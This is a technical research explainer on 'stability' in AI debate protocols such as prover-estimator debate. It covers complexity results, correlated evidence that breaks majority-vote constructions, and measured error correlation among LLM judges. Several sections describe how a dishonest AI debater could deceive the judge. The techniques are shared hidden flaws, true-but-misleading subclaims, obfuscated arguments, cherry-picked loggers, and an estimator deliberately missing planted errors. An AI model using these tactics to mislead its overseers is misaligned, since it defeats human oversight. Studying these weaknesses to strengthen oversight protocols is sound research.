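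Odekerken and colleagues prove that a computer can find the current status of a claim in polynomial time, while deciding whether that status is stable is coNP-complete. One can show that a claim is unstable by giving a single consistent set of further facts and working out that they change its status, but showing that it is stable requires ruling out every such set. The web shop example has four facts that investigators can check. Each can be confirmed, refuted or still open, which gives 81 states of knowledge, and every extra fact triples that number.

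Choosing a useful next question is harder still. A fact is relevant if, in some possible state of knowledge, the claim is unstable but learning that fact would make it stable. Deciding whether a fact is relevant requires searching through the states of knowledge and checking stability in each. This problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, which contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works whatever happens next?"

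The police used an approximation instead of waiting for a fast exact method. *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Bex and colleagues, 2022) developed it because efficiency problems had kept argument-based inquiry systems from wide use. According to *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020), the number of steps in an earlier version from 2019 grows with the square of the number of statements and rules. The approximation never reports an unstable claim as stable, but it misses some stable claims.

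Daphne Odekerken describes the finished system in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2023, edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues). It has 43 rules, 30 facts that it can ask about and seven possible conclusions, and hundreds of people had used it every day since its launch in September 2019. It asks relevant questions until all seven conclusions are stable. If the approximation misses a stable conclusion, someone may have to answer an unnecessary question, but this is a minor drawback given that the system doesn't stop too early.

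Exact methods have since become practical for systems of this size. Odekerken and colleagues presented exact programs for stability and relevance in 2023 and a revised version in 2025. The programs use answer set programming, a general technique for logical search problems. On real police data, the stability program ran about as fast as the approximation, and both programs were fast enough for a live conversation.

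### Algorithms that answer or report instability

For some optimisation problems, nobody needs to check stability. Max Cut is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. No known method solves every case in polynomial time. Bilu and Linial proposed studying only stable cases, arguing that a meaningful solution should not depend on the exact weights. A case is γ-stable if the best division stays the best when any of the weights grow by a factor of up to γ.

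Suppose the links between A and B and between B and C each have weight 10, and the link between A and C has weight 1. The best division separates B from the other two, cutting links with a total weight of 20. It stays the best until the weight of the link between A and C has grown tenfold, so the case is γ-stable for every γ below 10.

Makarychev, Makarychev and Vijayaraghavan (2013), in *Bilu–Linial Stable Instances of Max Cut and Minimum Multiway Cut*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for Max Cut that they call robust. If the case is stable enough, the algorithm finds the best division. Otherwise, it either finds the best division anyway or proves that the case is not stable enough. Earlier algorithms for stable cases could return a poor division without warning if the case was not stable enough.

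The algorithm first solves an easier problem. It gives each point an arrow of fixed length that can point in many directions, and spreads the arrows of linked points as far apart as the constraints allow. If all the arrows end up along a single line, their two directions give the two groups. This division must be the best one, because the best score in the easier problem is at least as high as the best score in the original. If the arrows do not line up, the case is not γ-stable for the values of γ that the theorem covers.

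Those values start at a constant times √(log n) × log log n for a network of n points. The best earlier algorithm needed a constant times √n. For a million points, these expressions are about 10 and 1,000, ignoring the constants. Makarychev and colleagues also give a robust algorithm for separating several chosen points in a network from one another by cutting connections with the smallest total weight. It works whenever γ is at least 4.

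This approach has limits. A robust algorithm for much less stable cases of Max Cut would improve the best known approximations for Sparsest Cut, another hard problem. For divisions into three or more groups, Makarychev and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve even extremely stable cases, unless randomised methods can quickly solve every problem in NP. *Bilu-Linial stability, certified algorithms and the Independent Set problem* (2018) proves strong limits for a version of the separation problem that removes points instead of links. The robust guarantee also no longer holds under a looser definition of stability, which lets the best division change slightly when the weights change. Makarychev and colleagues think this definition may be more realistic.

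A robust algorithm does not decide whether a case is stable. If the arrows line up in an unstable case, it returns the best division, which is enough for someone who only wants the answer, but it does not report whether the case is stable.

### Why a debate step is usually easier to check

The circuit proof requires the number of subclaims, q, to grow without limit, but the designer of a debate can keep q small. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, the time to run the combining rule once grows in proportion to q times the length of the original question, so the 512 runs needed to check nine subclaims take little computation. Their bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 134 million for nine subclaims. A developer who can run that much computation can easily run the check.

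Alice can also make a large step easy to check by choosing a simple rule. If her conclusion requires at least 600 positive studies out of 1,000, the judge needs only the formula for counting rules. A protocol can refuse any rule whose level is hard to confirm, but it will then reject some stable arguments.

The stability of a whole tree can still be hard to compute when every step is small, because the same fact can appear on many branches. Any logical formula can be broken into steps with two or three subclaims each. If its variables appear repeatedly as leaves, deciding whether some set of wrong facts could overturn the top claim is again the satisfiability problem.

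Multiplying the levels of the layers avoids this calculation and still gives a valid upper bound, but the bound can be much too high. Suppose that a conclusion requires nine subclaims, all of which depend on the same thermometer reading. The step has level 9, but if the reading has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion does too. Debate protocols must use the higher figure because Bob's probabilities can imply that no two of the nine subclaims ever fail together, even though a single thermometer could not produce that pattern of errors.

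Like the police approximation, this bound never makes an argument look more stable than it is, but it can make a stable one look fragile. That mistake is more serious in a debate, because a judge who enforces a limit on the level rejects a true conclusion, whereas the police only ask an unnecessary question.

Prover-estimator debate also runs without a stability check, but when an estimator defeats an argument by assigning low probabilities, the judge does not learn whether the argument was false or only fragile. The Max Cut algorithm, by contrast, proves that the case was not stable enough whenever it fails to find the best division.

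## Constructed arguments that look stable and are wrong

The approximations used by the Dutch police and by debate protocols err on the safe side, because they can only make a stable argument look fragile. A dishonest debater wants to make a fragile argument look stable. One way is to rest the conclusion on many pieces of evidence that look independent but share a hidden flaw, so that a vote among them seems to give much more protection than it does.

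### Making an argument stable by voting

The first version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on prover-estimator debate (June 2025) describes a method for turning fragile arguments into stable ones. The method follows John von Neumann, who showed in the 1950s how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts by running several copies of each part and taking a majority vote.

The recipe needs a lot of evidence. Under Definition 8.1 of that version, a problem is s-supported if each basic judgement in the argument has s pieces of evidence, each very likely to be right whatever the other pieces show.

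Suppose a shipment of grain is safe only if it contains no dangerous mould and no banned pesticide. Alice's argument that it is safe has two subclaims, and both must hold. To apply the recipe, she replaces each subclaim with nine copies, rests each copy on a different laboratory's test, and lets the majority of the nine decide. The step now has 18 subclaims. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, then using one test for mould and one for pesticide would give at least one wrong result for 19% of shipments, while using nine tests for each would give at least one wrong majority for only about 0.18%.

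In a deeper tree, the votes nest, and every copy needs fresh evidence all the way down. With nine copies at each of four levels, each leaf of the original argument needs 9^4, or 6,561, independent pieces of evidence.

Under Theorem 8.3, the recipe turns any problem with enough support of this kind into a new problem that has a stable argument and, with high probability, the same answer as the original. The definition of "stable" at the time was demanding. If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims were off by no more than some fixed amount, his probability for the conclusion could be off by at most half that amount. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, someone who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with, say, 95%.

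Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that nobody can verify the independence of the evidence by calling the oracle, their model of the human judge. The judge answers one question at a time, while independence concerns how errors across many answers occur together. Someone has to establish independence by other means, and the safety of any protocol that uses the recipe depends on it. The proof that a dishonest prover cannot gain an advantage does not need a stable argument, but after the transformation it applies to the new problem rather than the original one. If most of the laboratory tests are wrong, the debate will correctly settle what most of the tests indicate, and the judge will have the wrong answer about the grain.

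### Nine tests with one hidden flaw

Now suppose that all nine laboratories bought their mould kits from the same production run, and that one run in ten is defective, with kits that always give the wrong result. Each test is still wrong for 10% of shipments, so an inspector who compares single tests with the truth will find the same error rate as before. But the majority of the nine is now wrong for 10% of shipments, compared with about 0.09% if the kits fail independently.

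More tests from the same run would not help. The majority of 25 kits from a single run would still be wrong for one shipment in ten, while the majority of 25 independent tests would be wrong for about one in six million.

The 2026 forum note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* uses a shared blind spot of this kind against the voting recipe. Its arithmetic is right, but it wrongly presents the blind spot, in which all the pieces fail together, as the worst case. If a bad chemical is on the market for 18% of shipments and reaches a random five of the nine laboratories each time, each test is again wrong 10% of the time (18% × 5/9), but the majority is wrong for 18% of shipments, compared with 10% when all nine tests fail together.

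| How the nine tests fail | Each test wrong | Majority wrong | Correlation between two tests' errors | Effective number of independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 0.09% | 0 | 9 |
| All nine together | 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| A random five together | 10% | 18% | 0.44 | 2.0 |

No pattern of errors can do worse than 18%, because the vote's stability level is 1.8.

The last column uses a formula from survey statistics. If n tests each have errors with variance v, and any two of them have correlation r, the average of their errors has variance

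(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the tests were independent, the variance would be v/n. Because they are correlated, n tests average out only as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. When r is 0.01, a hundred tests are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to about 91. However many tests Alice adds, the equivalent number of independent tests never exceeds 1/r, which is 100.

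The effective number is a poor guide to how often a vote fails. In the table, the tests that fail in random groups of five count as two independent votes and those that fail all together count as one, but the majority is wrong nearly twice as often with the groups of five. Five errors are just enough to make the majority wrong, so a given number of errors produces more wrong votes when they come in fives.

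*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* also describes a ceiling on how often a large vote can fail, given only the error rate p of each piece and the correlation r. It assumes that the pieces are interchangeable. Each case then has some underlying error rate, which averages p over all cases and has variance rp(1 − p), and a very large vote fails when that rate passes one half. A standard inequality (Cantelli's) limits the chance of this to

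rp(1 − p) / (rp(1 − p) + (1/2 − p)²).

With p at 10% and r at 0.01, the ceiling is about 0.56%. That many independent tests would almost never produce a wrong majority, so even this weak correlation could leave a 1 in 180 risk that more testing would not remove.

### Finding a shared flaw takes joint records

If an inspector checks all nine tests on one shipment to detect a shared production run, and all nine are correct, the inspector should be slightly more suspicious that the tests share a flaw. All nine would be correct 90% of the time with kits from one run, but only 39% of the time with independent kits.

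The difference shows up only in joint records, which list the errors of several tests on the same shipments. Two independent tests are both wrong for 1% of shipments, while two tests from the same run are both wrong for 10%, so a hundred shipments with known answers would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. Weaker correlations need longer records. If two tests are independent, the correlation measured over N shipments typically differs from zero by about 1/√N. Detecting a correlation of r with reasonable confidence therefore takes about 4/r² shipments, or 40,000 when r is 0.01. Recording all nine tests gives 36 pairs for each shipment, which reduces the number of shipments needed to about 1,100.

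AI systems that act as judges can make many of the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' individual error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, which did not show whether they made the same errors. But all nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, and a larger panel of similar models would be worth at most about 2.6.

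When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they were independent. The whole panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%.

Some sentence pairs are harder than others, so the models could make the same errors without sharing a flaw. Kohli allowed for this and found that difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure. Weighting the votes by accuracy or combining them in other standard ways closed at most 11% of the gap. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but greater accuracy did not make the votes more independent in these tests. The panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 votes on every task, whether it scored 69% or 93%.

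Using sources that look different reduces the problem but does not remove it. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Errors were less correlated between different models (0.24 on average) than between two judges that differed only in their training seed (0.36 to 0.39). However, changing the model family, prompt style or seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

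A judge in a debate usually has less to work with than these researchers, who knew the right answers and had the same sources answer the same thousand questions. Debate is meant for questions whose answers the judge doesn't know, and Alice chooses the sources, so she can cite laboratories that have never appeared together. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates with the same prover and refusing to rely on a vote when the upper bound on its failure rate is too high. The note concedes that a patient debater could build a clean record before attacking. The correlation in that record would be close to zero because the shared flaw would not yet have affected those debates.

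### The correction of July 2026

The paper no longer includes the voting recipe. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues replaced the definition of stability that the recipe relied on, because their main theorem failed under the old definition.

The old definition limited the error in each conditional probability, which is the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to earlier subclaims. The new definition limits only the error in each marginal probability, which is the overall chance that a subclaim is true, ignoring the others. It allows any correlation between the errors.

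Suppose a larger shipment of grain must pass fifty separate checks, a majority of nine tests decides each check, and all 450 tests are correct. If the conditional error for each test is at most 10%, each majority is wrong at most 0.09% of the time and the whole conclusion at most 4.5% of the time. That is less than half of 10%, so the argument met the old standard for errors of this size.

Bob can still deny the conclusion completely while staying close to the truth about every test. He claims that exactly one of the fifty checks has failed, equally likely to be any of them, and that a random five of its nine tests are wrong. This implies that the shipment is certainly unsafe, but the marginal probability he gives for an error in any particular test is only 1/50 × 5/9, or about 1.1%. Whichever test Alice pursues, she can show only that his probability is off by about that much.

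Bob's conditional probabilities are far from the truth, since after 49 sound checks he must believe the fiftieth has failed. The old definition therefore ignored this strategy. Under the new one, the argument's level is 50 × 1.8, or 90, which correctly measures how thinly Bob can spread his doubt.

The correction also rules out the recipe's original aim, which was to halve errors at every step. The level is at least 1 for any rule whose output can change, so at best an error passes up the tree without growing.

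Adding votes also no longer lowers the level, because the new definition does not take independence into account. A unanimous majority vote has level 1.5 with three votes, 1.8 with nine and 1.98 with ninety-nine.

An argument can easily reach the lowest level by using a bad rule. Alice might propose that a drug works if at least one of nine studies is positive. If all nine are positive, only errors in all nine could overturn her conclusion, so her argument has level 1, the most stable possible. But it is nearly worthless, because her rule would approve any drug that got one lucky result in nine studies.

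### True reports and a false conclusion

Since the correction, a low level has protected the judge against false answers that occur together, but true answers can still mislead the judge in combination. The theorems rule this out by assuming that the combining rule is valid, so the question of independence is now part of whether that assumption holds.

The mould tests are a numerical example of this move. Alice's rule is that the grain is free of mould if most of the nine tests come back clean. The rule gives the right answer for 99.91% of shipments if the kits are independent, and for 90% if they come from one production run. When all nine tests come back clean, the level is 1.8 in both cases, so a judge has to find out where the kits came from to know whether the rule is good enough.

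Where such a flaw ends up depends on how the subclaims are worded. Suppose Alice argues that a vitamin pill prevents heart attacks, and cites nine studies that each found fewer heart attacks among people who took it. In all nine, the people who took the pill also exercised more, which explains the whole difference. Exercise is a confounder, a separate cause that makes the pill look effective.

If each subclaim is that a particular study reports fewer heart attacks among people who took the pill, all nine are true. The majority rule gives a false conclusion at level 1.8, and Bob won't find a lie however many reports he checks.

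Li and colleagues word the subclaims differently in an example about published papers, where each subclaim is that a paper is correct and supports the main claim. With that wording, all nine of Alice's subclaims are false, because none of the studies supports the claim about the pill. Bob can now easily refute the argument by picking any subclaim and showing the judge what is wrong with it. Checking subclaims could not refute the first version, even though the studies shared the same flaw.

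If Alice is dishonest, she will prefer the first wording. An honest debater might prefer it too, because anyone can confirm what a study reports, but deciding whether the study is correct takes expertise. To reject the argument, the judge must see that nine true reports could all be misleading for the same reason.

The second wording still fails if the judge cannot recognise the confounder when looking at a single study. Bob then leads the debate to a false leaf and the judge rules that it is true. Charlie Steiner raised a similar problem in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asking what happens if people have a systematic bias, such as rating every claim with a negative tone as improbable. Irving replied that debate speeds up a very large evaluation that people could in principle carry out in full, and that systematic bias can make even the full evaluation wrong. He thought some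 protocols might tolerate certain kinds of systematic error, but called such error a big issue that needed more work.

*How to Avoid Debate* suggests making human judgements more robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Both would catch careless mistakes. But someone who has never heard of the confounder will miss it however the question is phrased, and several people with the same training may all miss it. Their answers would then agree, and a formal check would correctly show that changing one or two of them doesn't change the result.

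### Redundant evidence from algebra

Mathematics offers a way to produce abundant independent evidence for any problem. Irving mentioned this method in the comments on his post with Brown-Cohen as one of the "silly things" that would be possible if the prover did not have to know the answers to her own subclaims.

The method turns a table of yes-or-no answers into a formula. Suppose the answers to questions (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) are yes, written as 1, and the answer to question (1,1) is no, written as 0. The formula 1 − xy gives all four answers. It is called a multilinear extension of the table, multilinear because no variable has a power above one and an extension because it also has values at points outside the table. The arithmetic uses a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 10, where each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. At (2,3) the formula gives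 1 − 6 = −5, which equals 6 in this field.

These extra values carry information about the original answers. The points (2,3), (3,5) and (4,7) lie on a straight line through (1,1), and the formula's values there are 6, 8 and 6. Along any line the formula is at most quadratic, so three values determine the rest, and the value at (1,1) must be

3 × 6 − 3 × 8 + 6 = 0.

Three points outside the table gave the answer to the fourth question. In this field, twelve lines pass through (1,1) and share no other point, so there are at least twelve separate ways to work out the same answer. Larger fields offer many more, and a vote over the answers from all these lines would look very stable.

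Values outside the table can be extremely hard to find. A table with thirty yes-or-no labels has about a billion entries, and a value outside it generally depends on all of them. At the point where every label equals one half (which is 6 in the field above, since 6 + 6 leaves remainder 1), the value is the average of the whole table. Alice may be able to answer any one of the billion questions quickly without knowing how many of the answers are yes. This is why Irving stressed that the prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly. Without that requirement, every problem would count as having a stable argument, including problems whose stable arguments nobody could use.

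To apply the method to the factoring argument, let x be the product of two large secret primes. Each number is labeled by its binary digits, and its entry in the table is 1 if it is not a factor of x, leaving aside 1 and x themselves. Alice falsely claims that every entry is 1. The formula for a table of ones equals 1 at every point, so she can produce as many values as anyone asks for, and they agree perfectly along every line.

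The true table contains two zeros, one for each prime factor, and Alice's lie about those two entries changes the formula almost everywhere. For a number with 2,048 binary digits and a field of three million elements, at least 99.9% of her values are false, so a single random check would almost certainly land on a false value. But the judge could not recognise it as false, because anyone who could calculate the true values could use them to find the factors.

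*How to Avoid Debate* uses this kind of re-encoding for computations that consult a database, where it works better because someone who holds the whole database can calculate the extra values. Human judgement presents another obstacle, since no question in ordinary language corresponds to point (2,3) and a person asked about it would have nothing to judge. Li and colleagues think it implausible that algebraic methods of this sort can be adapted to human judgement, because one would essentially need to read the code that implements that judgement.

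### When the judge relaxes

Li and colleagues argue that people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements and could still collapse if one of those judgements changed. But if a judge gives less scrutiny to arguments without this weakness, dishonest debaters have a reason to produce arguments with low levels, and the examples above show several ways to do it.

The error rates in those examples also understate the danger if Alice can control when the flaw occurs. If she knows which shipments went through the defective kits, she can cite the nine tests only for those shipments. The kits may be wrong for just 10% of all shipments, but they are wrong every time she uses this argument. An honest debater who trusts the same kits would also mislead the judge, but less often.

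When a fragile argument looks stable, the harm depends on what the judge does with a low level. Prover-estimator debate remains sound even then. But the protocol of Li and colleagues relies on the level to decide which arguments may proceed and how many times to run the debate, so a wrong combining rule can leave the judge with far too few checks.

Suppose the conclusion at each of four steps requires all nine subclaims, but Alice persuades the judge that a majority is enough. At every step she claims that all nine are true, but one is false. The judge calculates a level of 1.8 and runs thirty debates, expecting to catch a false claim with 95% probability. But Bob has only a one in nine chance of picking the false subclaim at each step, so each debate has about a 0.015% chance of reaching a false leaf. Over thirty debates, the chance of catching Alice is less than 0.5%.

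## Whether debaters can argue about stability itself

If no outside check can establish that an argument is stable, the debaters could treat its stability as another disputed claim. The June 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper needed independent evidence to make arguments stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested there that people might establish this independence by using what they know about the causal structure behind the evidence, or by "further debate about that structure".

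The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds research on such questions through its Alignment Project. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the project's research agenda, lists judging the independence of evidence as an open problem. One subproblem is whether methods like debate could settle questions about independence recursively, perhaps in a special form that is efficient only for those questions.

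Debaters arguing about stability may disagree about which errors would overturn the conclusion, which the judge can settle by applying the combining rule. They may also disagree about whether those errors are likely to occur together, but the rule does not help the judge decide that.

### Naming a set of errors

Suppose a ship carries medicine that must stay below 8 °C. Each of the voyage's three legs has its own three temperature loggers. Under Alice's combining rule, a leg was cold if at least two of its loggers show that it was, and the medicine is usable if all three legs were cold. All nine show that their legs were cold.

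Alice claims that overturning her conclusion would take at least five errors, since nine loggers agree. Bob names loggers 4 and 5, both from the second leg. The judge reverses those two answers and applies the rule. Only one logger on the second leg now shows cold, so the leg fails, and so does the conclusion. This refutes Alice's claim, and the judge had to apply the rule only once, without knowing anything about loggers.

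Alice can retreat to the true claim that no single error overturns her conclusion. A weight of 1/2 on each of the nine subclaims is then a fractional certificate, so the level is at most 4.5, which is also the exact level. Her original claim would have implied a level of at most 1.8.

Bob's pair of loggers shows only that the level is at least 1. To prove that it is 4.5, he has to list all nine pairs of loggers that share a leg, with a weight of 1/2 on each pair.

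In a large step, the judge depends on Bob to find the sets. If Bob names none, there may be none, or he may have missed one, since the search can be as hard as satisfiability. Alice could then claim that a fragile step is stable, and neither debater could find the set that refutes her. A debate about stability can therefore suffer from obfuscation too, unless the protocol allows only small steps or simple rules.

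### Whether the errors occur together

Bob now claims that one technician calibrated all three loggers on the second leg against a reference thermometer that reads four degrees too low, so they would all record medicine at 10 °C as 6 °C. Alice denies it.

Suppose each logger is wrong on 2% of voyages. Loggers 4 and 5 are then both wrong on 0.04% of voyages if their errors are independent, and on 2% if they always fail together. As with the mould tests, the judge cannot tell the two cases apart by examining the loggers one at a time.

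If all nine loggers err independently, the majority is wrong on at least one leg in about 0.35% of voyages. If the loggers on each leg share a flaw, with a separate flaw for each leg, this error rate is 5.9%. The stability level is 4.5 in both cases and allows for an error rate as high as 9%. The dispute about the thermometer is therefore about whether the combining rule is valid, meaning whether agreement between two loggers is a good enough reason to believe that a leg was cold.

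Barnes and Christiano had a rule that would let debaters state such a disagreement precisely. They had noticed that separate probabilities could not express everything an honest debater knew. For example, the debater might know that claims A and B cannot both be true, without knowing which is false. Their rule therefore had debaters condition each answer on earlier ones. The honest debater could then give A a probability of 50%, and B a probability of 0% if A is true.

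In the medicine example, the debaters would estimate the chance that logger 5 is wrong if logger 4 is wrong. Alice would answer 2% and Bob 100%. The independence of the loggers' errors would then be a subclaim with two competing answers, but the judge would still need a way to decide between them.

### The regress

To defend her answer, Alice has to argue that the loggers are separate. Suppose the debaters agree on five ways two loggers could share a flaw: the same production batch, technician, software, battery supplier or position beside a cooling vent. Only pairs of loggers on the same leg matter, and there are nine of these. Alice must rule out all five ways for each pair, so her argument has 45 subclaims, all of which must hold.

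This new argument has level 45, ten times the level of the argument it supports. Bob would have to doubt each logger by about 22% to deny outright that the medicine stayed cold, but he needs only about 2.2% doubt on each subclaim to deny outright that the loggers are separate. Bob is in a much better position if he knows of a real link, because an argument that names one link has level 1.

Alice could support each subclaim with several documents and let the majority decide. But she would then have to show that the documents are independent, and they may all come from the same office. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* mentions recursive debate about independence as a possible defence, but warns that this could lead to a regress.

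The regress ends if the debate reaches a claim that the judge can settle alone. The judge can settle a dispute about which errors would overturn the conclusion once they can read the combining rule. Records can settle a dispute about sources. If different laboratories calibrated loggers 4 and 5 and filed their certificates before the voyage, the judge can look up both. The certificates would rule out a shared technician, but the loggers could still run the same faulty software.

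A known causal structure can rule out more, because it shows every route by which one flaw could affect several pieces of evidence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives the example of a small logic circuit with random inputs. Treating all its gates as independent gives a 47% chance that the output is 1, but the true chance is 25%. The wiring diagram shows that two of the gates share an input. A judge would need something similar for the ship, such as the plans of a monitoring system whose designers kept the loggers separate.

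The regress has no natural stopping point when something nobody can inspect may link the arguments. For example, if one AI system writes nine arguments for a conclusion, all nine may depend on the same error from its training, and no certificate would show it.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau described a case where he thought it unclear what independent evidence would look like. He proposed testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clear.

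The shared flaw may also lie in the judge. AISI points out that the biases of human judges are highly correlated, over time and between judges. If such a bias makes nine weak pieces of evidence look convincing, it may also affect the judge's ruling on whether they are independent, and the debate would then end with the wrong answer.

Even good evidence of independence may not make a whole argument stable. AISI expects most practical arguments to have at least one unstable step, because someone has to spell out the problem before collecting evidence about it. In the medicine example, the limit of 8 °C might apply to the liquid in the vials, while the loggers measure the air around them. Using nine independent loggers would not correct that mistake. AISI suggests that accidental mistakes may do less harm than deliberate ones, and that a weaker form of stability might be enough to prevent deliberate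 ones. Researchers have yet to formalise this idea.

### Showing that a flaw would have come to light

An honest debater may also be able to defend a fragile argument by showing that the opponent would have found any flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that this could let a judge trust a long argument even though every step must hold.

Suppose a judge gives a proof a 50% chance of containing a mistake. If Bob would find an existing mistake 99% of the time and he finds none, the chance falls to about 1%. If he would find it only 2% of the time, the chance falls to 49.5%. This calculation does not depend on the stability level, so a proof with a thousand essential steps can pass as easily as a majority vote.

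Barnes and Christiano listed three ways the defence can fail. The claim that Bob would have found a flaw may be false, as in the factoring argument. Alice may not know whether it is true. Or she may know that it is true but be unable to explain why to the judge, for example because she relies on an intuition built up from many similar cases.

A reader of their post suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other side's argument was obfuscated. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that it would work when the reasons for suspicion were hard to put into words. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. Debate is better suited to knowledge from step-by-step reasoning than to knowledge from patterns in many examples.

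In 2025, Barnes restated the aim as a protocol that detects when a debate follows the structure of the debaters' own understanding, so that the debaters could easily tell which branch contained any flaw.

The 2020 post includes a recipe for an argument that does not follow anyone's understanding. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a claim A that has a 50% chance of being true, such as that a hidden coin shows heads. She then makes two subclaims: A is true, and if A is true, F is true. Together they imply F, so the step is valid.

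Exactly one of the subclaims is false. If the coin shows heads, A is true and the second subclaim is false. If it shows tails, A is false, and the second subclaim counts as true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.

Alice splits each subclaim in the same way, using a new coin each time. After ten levels she has 1,024 leaves. Exactly one is false, and each leaf is equally likely to be the false one. Both debaters may know that F is false, but they can only guess where the argument goes wrong.

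A correct mathematical proof with 1,024 steps could have the same combining rules and combined level of 1,024, but mathematicians who understand the subject could quickly find a wrong lemma if there were one. The stability level cannot capture this difference because it depends only on the combining rules and the answers, while Barnes's condition depends on what the debaters know.

An argument can also be stable without meeting Barnes's condition, because Bob needs to understand it only when there are too few false subclaims for random checks to find.

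A judge who relies on Bob's understanding must also know that Bob is as capable as Alice. Another commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what would happen if Alice knew where a flaw was and Bob did not. Irving replied that their setting gives both debaters the same heuristics, for example when they are similar models or copies of the same one. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she could probably find arguments that Bob could not defend against. Bob's failure to find a flaw would then be weak evidence that there was none.

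Barnes described the aim without proposing a protocol that achieves it. A judge could plant errors in copies of an argument and count how many Bob finds. But a dishonest Bob would have a reason to miss them on purpose, since this would make Alice's honest argument look impossible to check. Even a protocol that met Barnes's condition would not cover everything AI systems know, because they may have no argument people can follow for some of it.

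### Who has to prove independence

When the debaters cannot settle whether two sources share a flaw, the judge needs a default. The judge can treat the sources as independent until Bob shows a link, or as dependent until Alice shows they are independent.

Christiano and colleagues study the first default in mathematics and call it the presumption of independence. If we know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how the events are related, our best guess for the probability that both occur is the product of their probabilities. If we later notice a link, we should revise the guess.

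Their main example is the number of primes x below a large number N for which x + 2 is also prime. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the presumption of independence gives about N/(ln N)² such pairs. Some links between x and x + 2 being prime are easy to find. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

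The same method fails badly for x and x + 1. It predicts about 5,200 pairs of primes below a million, but the only pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. In this case, the link between the two numbers is easy to notice.

Unlike the primes, the evidence in a debate can be chosen by a dishonest debater to mislead the judge. Christiano and colleagues show that this can work without any false statements. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and a judge who knows nothing else estimates their sum as 0. Alice knows that A is 1 and that B and C are −1, but she proves only that A is 1. The judge reasonably raises the estimate to 1, though the true sum is −1. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them, however good the judge's method is.

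In the medicine example, suppose the judge accepts the conclusion only if the chance of a wrong majority on any leg is below 1%. The two defaults then lead to opposite mistakes:

| Judge's default | Judge's estimate | Loggers are separate (true chance 0.35%) | Loggers on each leg share a flaw (true chance 5.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent until Bob shows a link | 0.35% | Accepts correctly | Accepts, with an estimate 17 times too low |
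| Dependent until Alice shows separation | 9%, the worst case | Rejects, with an estimate 25 times too high | Rejects correctly |

If the judge presumes independence, a dishonest Alice will look for sources whose link Bob cannot find, which threatens soundness. If the judge presumes dependence, a dishonest Bob can wait while an honest Alice tries to prove all 45 of her subclaims, which threatens completeness.

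The July 2026 definition of stability in effect adopts the second default, whereas the earlier voting recipe relied on independence.

Neither default protects the judge if Alice can see the readings before she chooses which loggers to cite. Suppose the second leg was warm. If only three loggers were on board, at least two would wrongly show cold about 0.12% of the time. If there were a hundred, at least two would wrongly show cold about 60% of the time, even if their errors were independent. Alice could cite those two and any third logger to get her majority. Both defaults assume that the cited loggers are no more likely to be wrong than the others, which is no longer true once she has picked them for their readings.

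*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) lists such cherry-picked arguments as an unsolved problem and leaves open who should be responsible for noticing them. It discusses a scoring method called surprise accounting, which penalises an argument for every computation it includes. This would favour short explanations and help people find better arguments, but would not stop a cherry-picked argument from misleading whoever evaluates it.

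A judge could divide the burden of proof instead. Alice would have to disclose where each logger came from, which other loggers were on board and how she chose the nine. The judge would then presume independence unless Bob named a link or a reading that she had left out. Bob could search these records and win with one specific objection that the judge can check. An honest Alice would not have to rule out every conceivable link, but the judge could still be misled by links that the records do not show.

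## Proofs about a protocol that does not check stability

In prover-estimator debate, neither the judge nor the debaters (Alice as prover, Bob as estimator) work out how stable Alice's argument is. They don't need to, because the scoring accounts for stability indirectly and keeps the debate safe whether or not the argument is stable. An honest Alice can count on a certain reward if her argument is stable, while a false claim earns her almost nothing on average, however she argues for it.

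### The rules

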